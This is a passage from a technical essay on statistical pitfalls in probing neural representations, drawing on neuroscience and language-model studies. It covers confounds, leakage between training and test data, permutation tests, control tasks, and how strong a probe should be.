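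By contrast, if the LSTM belongs to an observer and the private goal to the walker it is watching, the probe should score only 50 per cent on such pairs. This assumes that the observer also makes the same moves and has no private noise.

### Decisions and headings in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same confound when they record from animals in mazes. In *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained mice to run on a ball through a virtual corridor and turn at the end towards whichever wall had stripes. They recorded from posterior parietal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to both decisions and navigation. The cells appeared to form two groups, one active on trials that ended with a left turn and the other on trials that ended with a right turn. Within each group, different cells fired at different points along the corridor, forming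 sequences similar to those found in an earlier study of a memory task.

However, the mice usually began to turn before they reached the end of the corridor, so their heading increasingly predicted their choice. One neuron fired mainly when the mouse was about 60 cm along the corridor and heading about 20 degrees to the right. It fired most often before right turns, but also on the occasional left-turn trial in which the mouse was at the same position and heading.

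Krumin and colleagues compared models that predicted each neuron's activity from different variables. They excluded the parts of the corridor where heading and choice were almost interchangeable (AUC above 0.95), and these always included the end. Across 7,646 neurons, predictions from position and heading correlated better with the recorded activity than predictions from position and choice, by 5.6 percentage points. Adding choice to the first model improved it by 0.4 points, while adding heading to the second improved it by 6.1.

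These models predict neural activity from behaviour, which is the reverse of what a probe does. The researchers also built a decoder that predicted behaviour from neural activity. It predicted the final choice about as accurately as the mouse's actual heading did, similar to the result for the drifting agent.

Heading therefore explains most of these cells' apparent selectivity for the upcoming choice. The region may still contain a decision signal, since a mouse may head left because it has decided to go left. Krumin and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot fully separate the trajectory from a decision that develops along with it. Similarly, the fork agent's drift may result from a stored route, in which case the position baseline predicts the choice because the agent has a real intention. But the baseline does show that the state probe's 82 per cent is poor evidence for such an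 intention.

Choice sometimes predicts neural activity better than visible behavior does. Ohnuki, Osako and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic coordination of the perirhinal cortical neurons supports coherent representations*, recorded from the perirhinal cortex of rats, an area involved in associative memory. An image or a smell told the rat whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. In two of the rats, the researchers also measured head angle and compared how well it and choice predicted the activity of 105 neurons.

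Choice was the better predictor for most neurons. Its median advantage was 4.28 per cent just before the rat left the central port and 32.07 per cent around the time of the reward. The rat had already chosen by then, so only the smaller figure concerns an upcoming choice, and the advantage at that earlier stage varied widely between neurons.

The researchers also checked whether the later signal reflected only the rat's location or view. They delayed the reward while the rat stayed at the port it had chosen. Of the 73 neurons that distinguished left from right choices after the reward began, 52 did so more strongly then than during the delay. This is reasonable evidence that location doesn't fully explain the later signal. For the earlier signal, the main comparison is with head angle along a single axis, so other differences in posture could explain it.

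### A strong baseline for language-model agents

The text of a request can reveal what a language-model agent will do. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that had to either carry out a short request or ask a clarifying question. The models often asked questions even when the request was clear. Linear probes on the network's activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would ask. The best probes had AUCs between 0.997 and 1.0 in all five model families.

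The researchers then trained a baseline on the words of the prompt and on features such as the position of the requested item and the number of distracting items. On Qwen, one of the five families, this baseline reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99.

The models always chose their top-rated next word, so the prompt fully determined the reply. A good enough predictor could therefore have forecast every decision from the prompt alone, as the information inequality implies. Some of the baseline's features were also computed in advance, so it is closer to an estimate of the ceiling than to a baseline of matched capacity. The probes' remaining lead shows at most that the decision was somewhat easier to read from the activations. Zavattari and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and rest their main claim on interventions instead.

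They also used matched pairs for a second probe, which predicted whether the request was ambiguous. The two prompts in each pair contained the same instruction and differed only in the list of available items. The program would not run if it found any other difference. Both prompts in a pair always went into the same set, either training or test. As a further check, the researchers probed the activations at the last word of the instruction, which had to be identical for both prompts, so any success there would have revealed a bug.

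Text baselines sometimes fall further behind the probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On a second set of prompts by other writers, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. The probes still did better, but for some models the advantage was much smaller.

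*Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier trained on the prompt as a model decides whether to intervene. The probes were only modestly better before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially better afterwards. The paper attributes this change to decision information that the model develops during reasoning. But by then the model's input also includes its written reasoning, which the classifier never received. A fairer history baseline would include that text and might close much of the gap.

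## Can dependence between time steps produce a false result?

A probe can score close to 100 per cent on meaningless labels if rows from the same episode are in both the training and test sets, because it can identify the episode and reproduce its label. LSTM states are especially prone to this problem because LSTMs are designed to carry information from each step to the next.

### Recognising the episode

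If the forget gate of one cell-state entry stays at $f$ and the new input at each step is unrelated to the last, the correlation between the entry's values $k$ steps apart settles at about $f^k$. For values ten steps apart, the correlation is 0.90 with a forget gate of 0.99 and 0.001 with a forget gate of 0.5. The long memory that preserves information about the sign along the corridor therefore also makes the steps of an episode resemble each other.

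An intention label is usually constant within an episode, so a probe only has to work out which episode $e$ a state $s$ came from and which label $y$ goes with that episode:

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_e P(y \mid e)\, P(e \mid s).$$

In the fork task, suppose that the corridor is 40 steps long and the investigator records 200 episodes, or 8,000 rows. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.) The walls have a new random pattern in each episode. After each episode, the investigator flips a coin and labels all 40 of its rows "left" or "right" according to the result, rather than the agent's route. The states cannot contain the result of a later coin flip, so a valid test would give a score of about 50 per cent.

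If the investigator splits the data by row, with 6,400 rows for training and 1,600 for testing, the training set contains about 31 other rows from the same episode as any given test row. About 95 per cent of the time, these include the step just before or just after it. A linear probe on $h$ from a 256-unit LSTM has enough free parameters to fit any labels for 200 distinct states. If the states within each episode stay close together, the probe will also label most of the test rows correctly, perhaps 97 per cent of them.

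Splitting by episode, with 160 episodes for training and 40 for testing, brings the score back to about 50 per cent. The probe can still memorise the coin flips of the training episodes, but this doesn't help it predict those of the test episodes.

### Forty observations or 1,600

A correct split does not remove the dependence between the test rows. If a probe gets either all or none of an episode's rows right, 40 test episodes provide only 40 independent observations, and the standard error of a 50 per cent score is

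$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 40} = 7.9 \text{ points}.$$

Treating the 1,600 test rows as independent gives a standard error of 1.25 points instead. A score of 58 per cent would then seem to be more than six standard errors above chance, when it is only one.

In practice, a probe may be right at some steps of an episode and wrong at others. If $n$ is the number of test rows, $m$ the number per episode and $\rho$ the correlation between being right on two rows of the same episode, the effective sample size is

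$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,600 rows are equivalent to 78 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.7 points. Saving the state ten times as often would produce 16,000 rows but, at the same $\rho$, raise the effective sample size only to 80. More precision therefore requires more episodes. The simplest way to get a valid standard error is to compute one score per episode and measure how much those scores vary.

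### How much a leak matters

In published comparisons, the effect of allowing related examples in both the training and test sets varies widely in size. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes probes that detect false answers by language models, using a dataset with several questions about each person. On the Llama model, a probe with hidden layers had an AUC of 0.904 when questions about the same person could appear in both sets, and 0.765 when each person's questions were kept together. The AUC of another detection method on the same model fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

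In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 37 per cent of the positive test examples had another form of the same word in the training set. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set reduced one above-chance score to exactly chance (0.500) for every saved version of the model.

But a result from a leaky split can still be true. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used slowly changing sequences, in which neighbouring positions are nearly alike. The probes explained a median of 98.6 per cent of the variance under a random split and 97.6 per cent on sequences left out of training, so having neighbours of the test positions in the training data helped little.

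A leak can also push a score below chance. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consisted of pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. Splitting the data by row often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe tended to give the test row the label of its near-copy, which was wrong. Its accuracy was 24 per cent, against 56 per cent when both members stayed together. The matched fork-task episodes with opposite private goals would have the same problem if an investigator split pairs between the training and test sets.

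### Decoding pictures from a watermelon

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some researchers have reported accuracies above 95 per cent when decoding what a person sees, feels or attends to from EEG. Critics pointed out that many of these experiments present all the examples of one class in a continuous block and then divide the block between the training and test sets. The brain does respond to pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from that response and how much from slow drift in the signal.

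Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons, for over an hour each, to remove the brain's response altogether (*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*). They cut the recordings into blocks and labelled them as though the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments. In the picture experiment, for example, each of 40 classes received one block of 50 half-second samples. They did the same with recordings from ten people who had been listening to speech unrelated to the new labels. They trained a simple convolutional network to predict the labels.

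The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | Chance | Watermelon, blocks divided | Watermelon, whole blocks held out | Human, blocks divided | Human, whole blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture class | 2.5 | 88.8 | – | 69.8 | – |
| Emotion | 25 | 88.7 | 24.7 | 74.4 | 25.3 |
| Direction of attention | 50 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 93.3 | 59.3 |

Each picture class had only one block, so it was impossible to hold out whole blocks and still train on every class. Xu and colleagues describe the results for held-out blocks as chance level, though the 59.3 per cent for human attention is less clearly at chance than the others.

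In a further test, the researchers trained the network on 34 picture classes and gave it samples from the other six, so it could not label them correctly. In the watermelon data, it assigned 79 per cent of them to classes from neighbouring blocks. This is strong evidence that the network was recognising when a sample was recorded.

A block here corresponds to an episode in the fork task. However, splitting by episode may not be enough if the program carries the LSTM's state from one episode to the next and assigns the same goal to many episodes in a row. In that case, the investigator should hold out the whole run of episodes that share a goal.

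### A single long recording

Sometimes there is only one long episode to divide, and two series that change slowly over it often rise or fall together by accident. In a satirical study described in The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70 per cent of the mouse neurons he examined correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Both the neurons' activity and the price changed slowly.

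Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and an unrelated behaviour, which was either a switch between two states or a continuous signal. He predicted the behaviour from the neurons, and counted a false positive when the predictions beat guesses made without the neural data. Every simulation produced a false positive when the test trials were chosen at random. When the test trials were blocks of consecutive trials, 54 per cent of simulations produced one for the switching behaviour and 92 per cent for the continuous one. Training only on earlier trials and testing on later ones reduced these rates to 1 and 61 per cent.

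Separating the training and test trials in time did not solve the problem, because an accidental relationship between two slow trends can last well into the test period. This raises further doubt about Simmons-Edler and colleagues' ForageWorld probes, whose training and test data came from the same episodes. Harris's rates come from single sessions and do not directly apply to probes trained on many episodes, but holding out whole episodes would have settled the question.

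### Drifting neurons that seemed to encode value

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from an action. In a common model, the animal updates the value $Q_i$ of the action it has just taken according to the reward $R$ it received:

$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,[R(t) - Q_i(t)].$$

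Researchers estimate the values of two actions from an animal's choices and rewards, then regress each neuron's spike count on both. If exactly one of the two coefficients is significant, they classify the neuron as an action-value neuron. Studies using such methods had found that between 10 and 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum were action-value neurons.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. Such a neuron behaves like a cell-state entry with a forget gate of 1. The method classified 42 per cent of these unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced less than 10 per cent. It classified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode an action value as action-value neurons.

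Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and paired them with action values from an unrelated simulation. The method classified 36 per cent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons as action-value neurons.

The usual significance test assumes that trials are independent, so it treats large accidental correlations as rare. When both the firing rate and the action value drift, such correlations are common. In the simulations, faster drift in the firing rates produced more false positives. *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (Caie and Blohm, 2024) also found that the false-positive rate varied with how strongly each value depended on the one before.

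Collecting more trials doesn't help. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks and found no fewer false positives. Caie and Blohm explain that accidental correlations between two random walks stay just as large in a longer recording, while the threshold for significance falls.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed regressing each neuron's activity on the action values from its own session and on those from other sessions, then comparing the results. The drift is present in both cases, so the neuron's own session should give a stronger result only if the relationship is real. This permutation test identified 29 per cent of the simulated action-value neurons and about 10 per cent of the random-walk neurons, which was the chance rate.

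They then applied it to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The standard regression classified 32 per cent of neurons as encoding action values, compared with only 3.6 per cent for the permutation test. They used two tests at the 1 per cent level here, which would classify about 2 per cent of neurons this way by chance.

Another solution is to present trials with different reward probabilities in random order, each with its own cue. The researcher must then regress the spike counts on the assigned probabilities rather than on the animal's estimated values, which still change slowly. In simulations, this approach found 59 per cent of action-value neurons and misclassified only 8.5 per cent of random-walk neurons.

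### Correlated decision variables

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also described a confound that remains when trials are independent. They simulated a learner that adjusts its policy (its probability of choosing each action) without computing action values. They also simulated neurons that encoded this policy. The standard method classified 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons.

The policy rises with the value of one action and falls with the value of the other, so a policy neuron correlates with both. Because spike counts are noisy, often only one correlation is significant, and the method treats the other as if it were zero.

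Their solution uses the sum and difference of the two values. If both values have the same variance, the sum and difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should respond only to the difference, while a neuron that encodes one action value should respond to both. In an experiment with randomly ordered trials, a test requiring both responses classified 32 per cent of action-value neurons, 5 per cent of policy neurons and 0.2 per cent of random-walk neurons as encoding an action value.

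Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argued that the existing evidence could not show that the striatum represents action values, but they did not conclude that it doesn't.

### The 2021 reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings from 27 rats. They first tested their methods on simulated neurons that had no action-value signal but matched the real neurons' serial correlation. An ordinary regression test gave more than 10 per cent false positives, twice the expected rate. Four stricter tests gave about 5 per cent.

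One of these was the permutation test across sessions. Another replaced the animal's behaviour with simulated sessions. The other two used phase randomisation, which scrambles the timing of each neuron's activity while preserving the strength of its slow and fast fluctuations.

On the real data, every test but session permutation found significant action-value signals in all regions except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer action-value neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues think this test may be too strict for their data. The better side switched with every block and the blocks had similar lengths, so the action values in one session often resembled those in another. The activity of a real action-value neuron could therefore fit the action values from another session almost as well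 as those from its own.

That is a fair objection, but phase randomisation produced many false positives in Harris's simulations. The simulated neurons had irregular shifts in firing rate, while Shin and colleagues tested the method on a simpler kind of drift, in which each value is 0.8 times the last plus noise. The low error rate they found may not hold for real neurons with sudden shifts. The signals that survived session permutation are therefore the most convincing.

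The two studies also analysed different recordings, so each study's conclusion could be correct for its own data. On the issue of correlated variables, Shin and colleagues found that many neurons responded to mixtures of individual action values, their sum and their difference. This makes it harder to sort neurons into separate types, as researchers in the original debate had tried to do.

### Keeping related rows together

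The investigator should keep each episode's rows together, and should also put episodes in the same set if they share a map or a starting state, or are matched twins. They should use the same grouping when choosing the penalty. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a leaky split gave one probe 84.5 per cent and another 21.75 per cent. The paper recommends counting the groups that appear on both sides of a split and confirming that there are none.

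A claim about LSTM agents in general also needs several agents trained from different random seeds, because a thousand episodes from one agent still come from only one trained network. The investigator can use some agents to choose the layer, time step and kind of probe, then fit and test new probes on the others, again splitting by episode. If the probes score 70, 74, 78, 81 and 87 per cent on five held-out agents, the mean is 78 per cent and its standard error is 2.9 percentage points, however many rows came from each agent.

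### Shuffling labels between episodes

A permutation test shows what scores the whole procedure produces when the labels are meaningless. For the fork task, it works as follows:

1. Fit the probe with the real labels and record its test score.
2. Shuffle the 200 route labels between episodes, giving all 40 rows of an episode the same new label.
3. Repeat the entire fit, including the choice of penalty, and record the new score.
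4. Do this 999 times and count the shuffles $K$ that score at least as high as the real labels.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + K}{1 + 999}.$$

If no shuffle does as well as the real labels, $p$ is 0.001. Shuffling the labels row by row would break the link between steps of the same episode, so the shuffled scores would cluster too tightly around 50 per cent. Shuffling them by whole episode also reveals a leaky train-test split, because with such a split the shuffled labels score 97 per cent too.

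The shuffle assumes that any episode could have had any other episode's label. If the labels are mostly "left" on one map and mostly "right" on another, the experimenter should shuffle only within each map. If the experimenter assigned the goals by coin flip, it is even simpler to flip the coins again for each new set of labels. Harris calls this the pseudosession method and found it the most reliable of the methods he tested.

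For a single long run that passes many forks, Harris suggests sliding the recorded states forwards and backwards against the labels. With 19 shifts in each direction, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the correctly aligned data show a stronger association than all 38 shifted versions. This works if at least one of the series has no consistent trend from the start of a run to the end. Joining the end of the recording to its beginning avoids losing data, but it creates an artificial jump and many more false positives.

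### When labels depend on earlier actions

Sometimes the hidden variable is related to what the agent did. In *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, Harris and Miller (2023) consider a subject that repeatedly chooses left or right. In a "left" block, a stimulus appears on the left with probability 0.8. The subject receives a reward with probability 0.8 for choosing the same side as the stimulus and with probability 0.2 for choosing the other side.

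The researcher wants to know whether the subject can see the stimulus. A subject that sees only the rewards can still learn which side has been better lately, so its choices will match the stimuli more often than chance. A researcher who tests this match against a plain shuffle would wrongly conclude that the subject can see the stimulus.

A conditional randomisation test keeps the blocks, choices and rewards as they were and redraws only the stimuli, using the probabilities that would apply if the subject could not see them. If the subject chose left in a left block and received a reward, the probability that the stimulus was on the left is

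$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.94.$$

Without a reward, it is 0.5. The researcher redraws every stimulus many times and compares how well the choices match the real stimuli with how well they match the redrawn ones. At the 5 per cent level, the test gave a positive result in 41 of 1,000 simulations of a subject that could not see the stimulus and in 948 of 1,000 simulations of one that could.

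Harris and Miller show that redrawing each stimulus based only on earlier events can produce false positives. The stimulus affects the reward, and the reward affects the next choice, so the next choice contains information about the stimulus even if the subject never saw it.

For an LSTM agent that passes many forks, the investigator could use the same test with a probe's accuracy in place of the match between stimuli and choices. The test requires some randomness in the rewards. If a matching choice always brought a reward and any other choice never did, the choice and reward would determine the stimulus exactly, leaving no other stimulus to draw.

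### Controls for elapsed time

An LSTM can easily encode the time step, for example by adding a fixed amount to one entry of its state at every step. This can produce a false result when a label is more common at some steps than at others. Suppose that 100 corridors are 40 steps long and 100 are 20 steps long, and that the agent goes left in 80 of the long ones and 20 of the short ones. Every row after step 20 comes from a long corridor. A probe that uses only the time step, predicting "right" up to step 20 and "left" after it, has a balanced accuracy of 64 per cent.

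The investigator can train a baseline on the step number alone and score the main probe separately at each step. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how to build control labels for the same purpose. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning before answering, then copied single hidden states from this reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer directly. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict the label.

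States from one reasoning chain resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all states from the same question in one fold. The layer they studied in LLaMA supplied about 1.8 million states from only 9,120 questions.

Earlier states in a chain also recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The researchers tested for this with two control tasks. An origin control gives every state at a given position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. A within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but randomizes which questions succeed.

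The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks. Selectivity is the real probe's AUC minus the control probe's.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes could partly decode a state's position. The within-position control is more relevant to the real labels because it keeps their actual success rates. That control's AUC was only slightly above 0.5, so position explains little of the real probes' performance. Qwen's probe failed on a causal-judgement task, though the averages don't show it. Its AUC was 0.524 and its within-position selectivity was only 0.042.

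Neighbouring states in a real chain may tend to have the same label, and shuffling labels within positions breaks up these runs. The control therefore tests for the effect of position but not for accidental similarities between whole chains. In the fork task, shuffling labels separately at each step would likewise give a single episode a mixture of "left" and "right". Testing for both problems also requires shuffling the labels of whole episodes among episodes of the same length.

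## Is the probe reading the intention or computing it?

In version (b) of the fork task, a linear probe could predict every turn by adding up three stored sidesteps, even if the network had not yet added them up. Probes with hidden layers, like those used on OpenAI Five, can do much more of the computation themselves. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, because a weak probe can miss a route stored in an awkward form, while a strong probe can work out a route the network has not yet computed.

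### A route stored as two bits

In the fork task with two signs, the second of which can reverse the first, the correct turn is the product of $m_1$ and $m_2$. This is an exclusive-or of two bits: left if they match and right if they differ. Suppose that the state keeps $m_1$ and $m_2$ in separate entries and has no entry for the turn. (All fork-task numbers in this section are illustrative.)

A linear probe computes $u m_1 + v m_2 + b$ and predicts left if the result is positive. To be right every time, it would need

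$$u + v + b > 0, \quad -u - v + b > 0, \quad u - v + b < 0, \quad -u + v + b < 0.$$

Adding the two left-turn conditions gives $b > 0$, and adding the two right-turn conditions gives $b < 0$, so no weights can satisfy all four. Some weights get three of the four combinations right, but logistic regression will not converge to them, because its log loss is lowest when it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each turn for all four combinations.

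Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. With $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, the probe can compute

$$\text{score} = r(m_1 + m_2) + r(-m_1 - m_2) - 1,$$

which is $+1$ when the bits match and $-1$ when they differ. This probe predicts every turn, but it does the multiplication itself.

A large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes suggests that the state contains only the information needed to compute the turn, since a linear probe would probably have succeeded if the network had stored the turn itself. But the network could have computed the turn and stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

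### Black and white, or mine and yours

The first probes of Othello-GPT seemed to show that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, while probes with one hidden layer misclassified fewer than 2 per cent. The nonlinear probes did not work on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so they depended on something that training had produced.

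A later analysis showed that the labels were the problem. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A direction that means "black" on one move therefore means "white" on the next, and the two cancel out when a linear probe is trained on all the moves together. Linear probes were almost perfect when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", as in the scores that Garg compared with baselines.

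A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. The nonlinear probe had probably learned to combine these two facts, so it was doing part of the computation. Linear probes trained on only one player's moves also read the colours well, and the directions they found for the two players were nearly opposite.

The same could happen in the fork task if the network stored its planned turn as "towards the striped wall" and the stripes were on the left in half of the episodes. A linear probe for "left" would fail until the investigator relabelled the episodes. Trying many sets of labels makes a lucky result more likely, so the investigator should choose between them using data outside the test set.

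### A linear probe that could not succeed

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. Each probe took the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid.

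A probe with 1,024 hidden units was right about 70 per cent of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. According to the paper, this gap suggests that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

However, this linear probe would have struggled however the model encoded the grid. For activations $a$ and a square at $(x, y)$, the probe's score for "open floor" minus its score for "goal" has the form

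$$D = w^\top a + u x + v y + b.$$

The activations are the same for every square of a given grid, so $D$ changes by the same amount with each step along a row. Suppose the goal has open floor on either side. The probe labels both neighbours correctly only if $D$ is positive at each of them. But $D$ at the goal is the average of those two values, so it is also positive. The probe then mislabels the goal as open floor, even if the activations contain a perfect linear map of the grid.

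A fairer test would fit a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did for Othello, or give the probe the products of activations and coordinates. One of the study's comparisons, in which probes predicted the distance from the agent to the goal, doesn't have this problem. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the linear probe explained 42 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear probe 40 per cent. Afterwards, the linear probe explained 47 per cent and the nonlinear probe 36 per cent. But the nonlinear probe had a slightly smaller average error both times, so neither was clearly better.

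The researchers took more care over the probe's own computation when they decoded the agent's next ten moves. They used transformer decoders with one, two and four layers, and made them predict all ten moves at once because a decoder given its own earlier predictions might have continued a plausible path without reading it from the activations. The two-layer decoder did best overall. It predicted the next move with 66.5 per cent accuracy after the model's reasoning, and before the reasoning it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases.

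The paper argues that if the decoders had been solving the maze themselves, larger ones would have done consistently better, but the four-layer decoder did not. This is a useful check, but with only 3,000 training episodes, the largest decoder may have overfitted. The random-guessing baseline, about 0.1 per cent for five moves, is also too low, since consecutive moves along an open path often go in the same direction.

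### Linear probes can memorise too

These examples may seem to favour linear probes, provided that the labels and inputs are suitable. But a linear probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the state. A counting theorem from the information theorist Thomas Cover gives the number of ways to label $N$ points "left" or "right" that a linear probe with $D$ free parameters can reproduce:

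$$C(N, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The theorem assumes the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line. When $N$ is no larger than $D$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{N-1}$, so $C = 2^N$, the total number of possible labellings.

A linear probe on a 256-number state has 257 parameters, so it can perfectly separate 160 training episodes under any labels, even random ones. With 514 episodes it can do this for exactly half of all possible labellings, and with 600 for only about 2 in 10,000.

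Testing on new episodes exposes this kind of memorising, but it helps less when the same words, maps or levels appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe can memorise a label for each one and reuse it.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how well a probe can learn a task by itself. They probed ELMo, whose LSTM layers read a sentence in both directions, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the data was labeled an adverb.

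A word's random label doesn't depend on its context, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang also introduced selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results in per cent for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
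| Linear, limited to ten combinations of the inputs | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by 21.6 points on the control labels. Making the hidden layer much smaller barely lowered accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

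The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often labelled proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the probe was computing the label itself from the network's features.

Hidden layers may be more useful for harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix, reached 91.0 per cent accuracy. Probes with one and two hidden layers reached 90.5 and 92.8 per cent. They conclude that a bilinear probe cannot read all of the grammatical information. That is plausible, but only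 the two-layer probe's result supports it here, and that probe's selectivity was just 3.0.

### A control task for the fork

A similar control in the fork task needs something that recurs across episodes, as words recur across sentences. The investigator could create 1,000 wall patterns and use each in ten episodes, with the agent's route unrelated to the pattern. A coin flip would then give each pattern a control label, "left" or "right", for all ten of its episodes.

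Seven episodes of each pattern go in the training set and three in the test set. This deliberately breaks the rule of keeping episodes with the same map together, because a probe could not know the label of a pattern it had never seen. The investigator takes one state from each episode, at step 5, and fits the same kinds of probe to both sets of labels. The results might look like this, in per cent:

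| Probe | Route | Control label | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88 | 72 | 16 |
| One hidden layer | 90 | 93 | −3 |

With only 160 patterns, a linear probe could separate them under any labels, as Cover's theorem shows, so its control score could also be close to 100 per cent.

The negative selectivity shows that the larger probe can memorise patterns, but not that it did so to predict the route. Memorising patterns cannot help with the real task here, because the walls have nothing to do with the route. In Sokoban, the layout strongly affects the route, so a probe tested on its training levels could reuse the usual route for each one. Bush and colleagues avoided this by testing on different levels.

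This control also does not replace those that shuffle labels between whole episodes or within time steps, which test for dependence and timing effects.

### When the state helps with random labels

Control tasks are based on the idea that only the probe can learn the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2, an early transformer language model. They gave each word a random part of speech and trained probes on both the ordinary network and a copy with random weights.

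The control score depended on the network as well as the probe. With a probe that had hidden layers, accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the trained network and 45.7 per cent on the untrained one. With logistic regression, it was 48.8 and 35.8 per cent. Training had probably made the words easier to tell apart, which also made their random labels easier to learn.

Selectivity therefore depends partly on the representation. In the fork task, if an LSTM kept a detailed record of the walls, the probe could easily learn the control labels, which would lower its selectivity even if the LSTM's state also contained a clear signal for the route. So selectivity is more useful for comparing probes of the same state than for comparing layers or agents.

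Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes on ELMo were slightly more accurate on the first LSTM layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but that selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. The higher selectivity may therefore show only that this layer has discarded more information about individual words.

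*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, but in practice they can favour different methods. Li and colleagues also tested prompting, which adds a trained prefix to the input and has the language model itself give the answer. Prompting did worst of their three methods on the random-label control, with the lowest selectivity. But it learned the least by itself when measured on the network with random weights, where it scored 13.1 per cent on the real labels, barely above the majority-class rate of 12.6. The other two methods scored 38.8 and 47.9.

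The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a network with random weights still responds to its input, so its representations are not fully random. But they are a good reason to report both controls.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If $q$ is the probe's predicted distribution over routes $Y$ and $p$ the true one given the state $S$, the probe's expected log loss is

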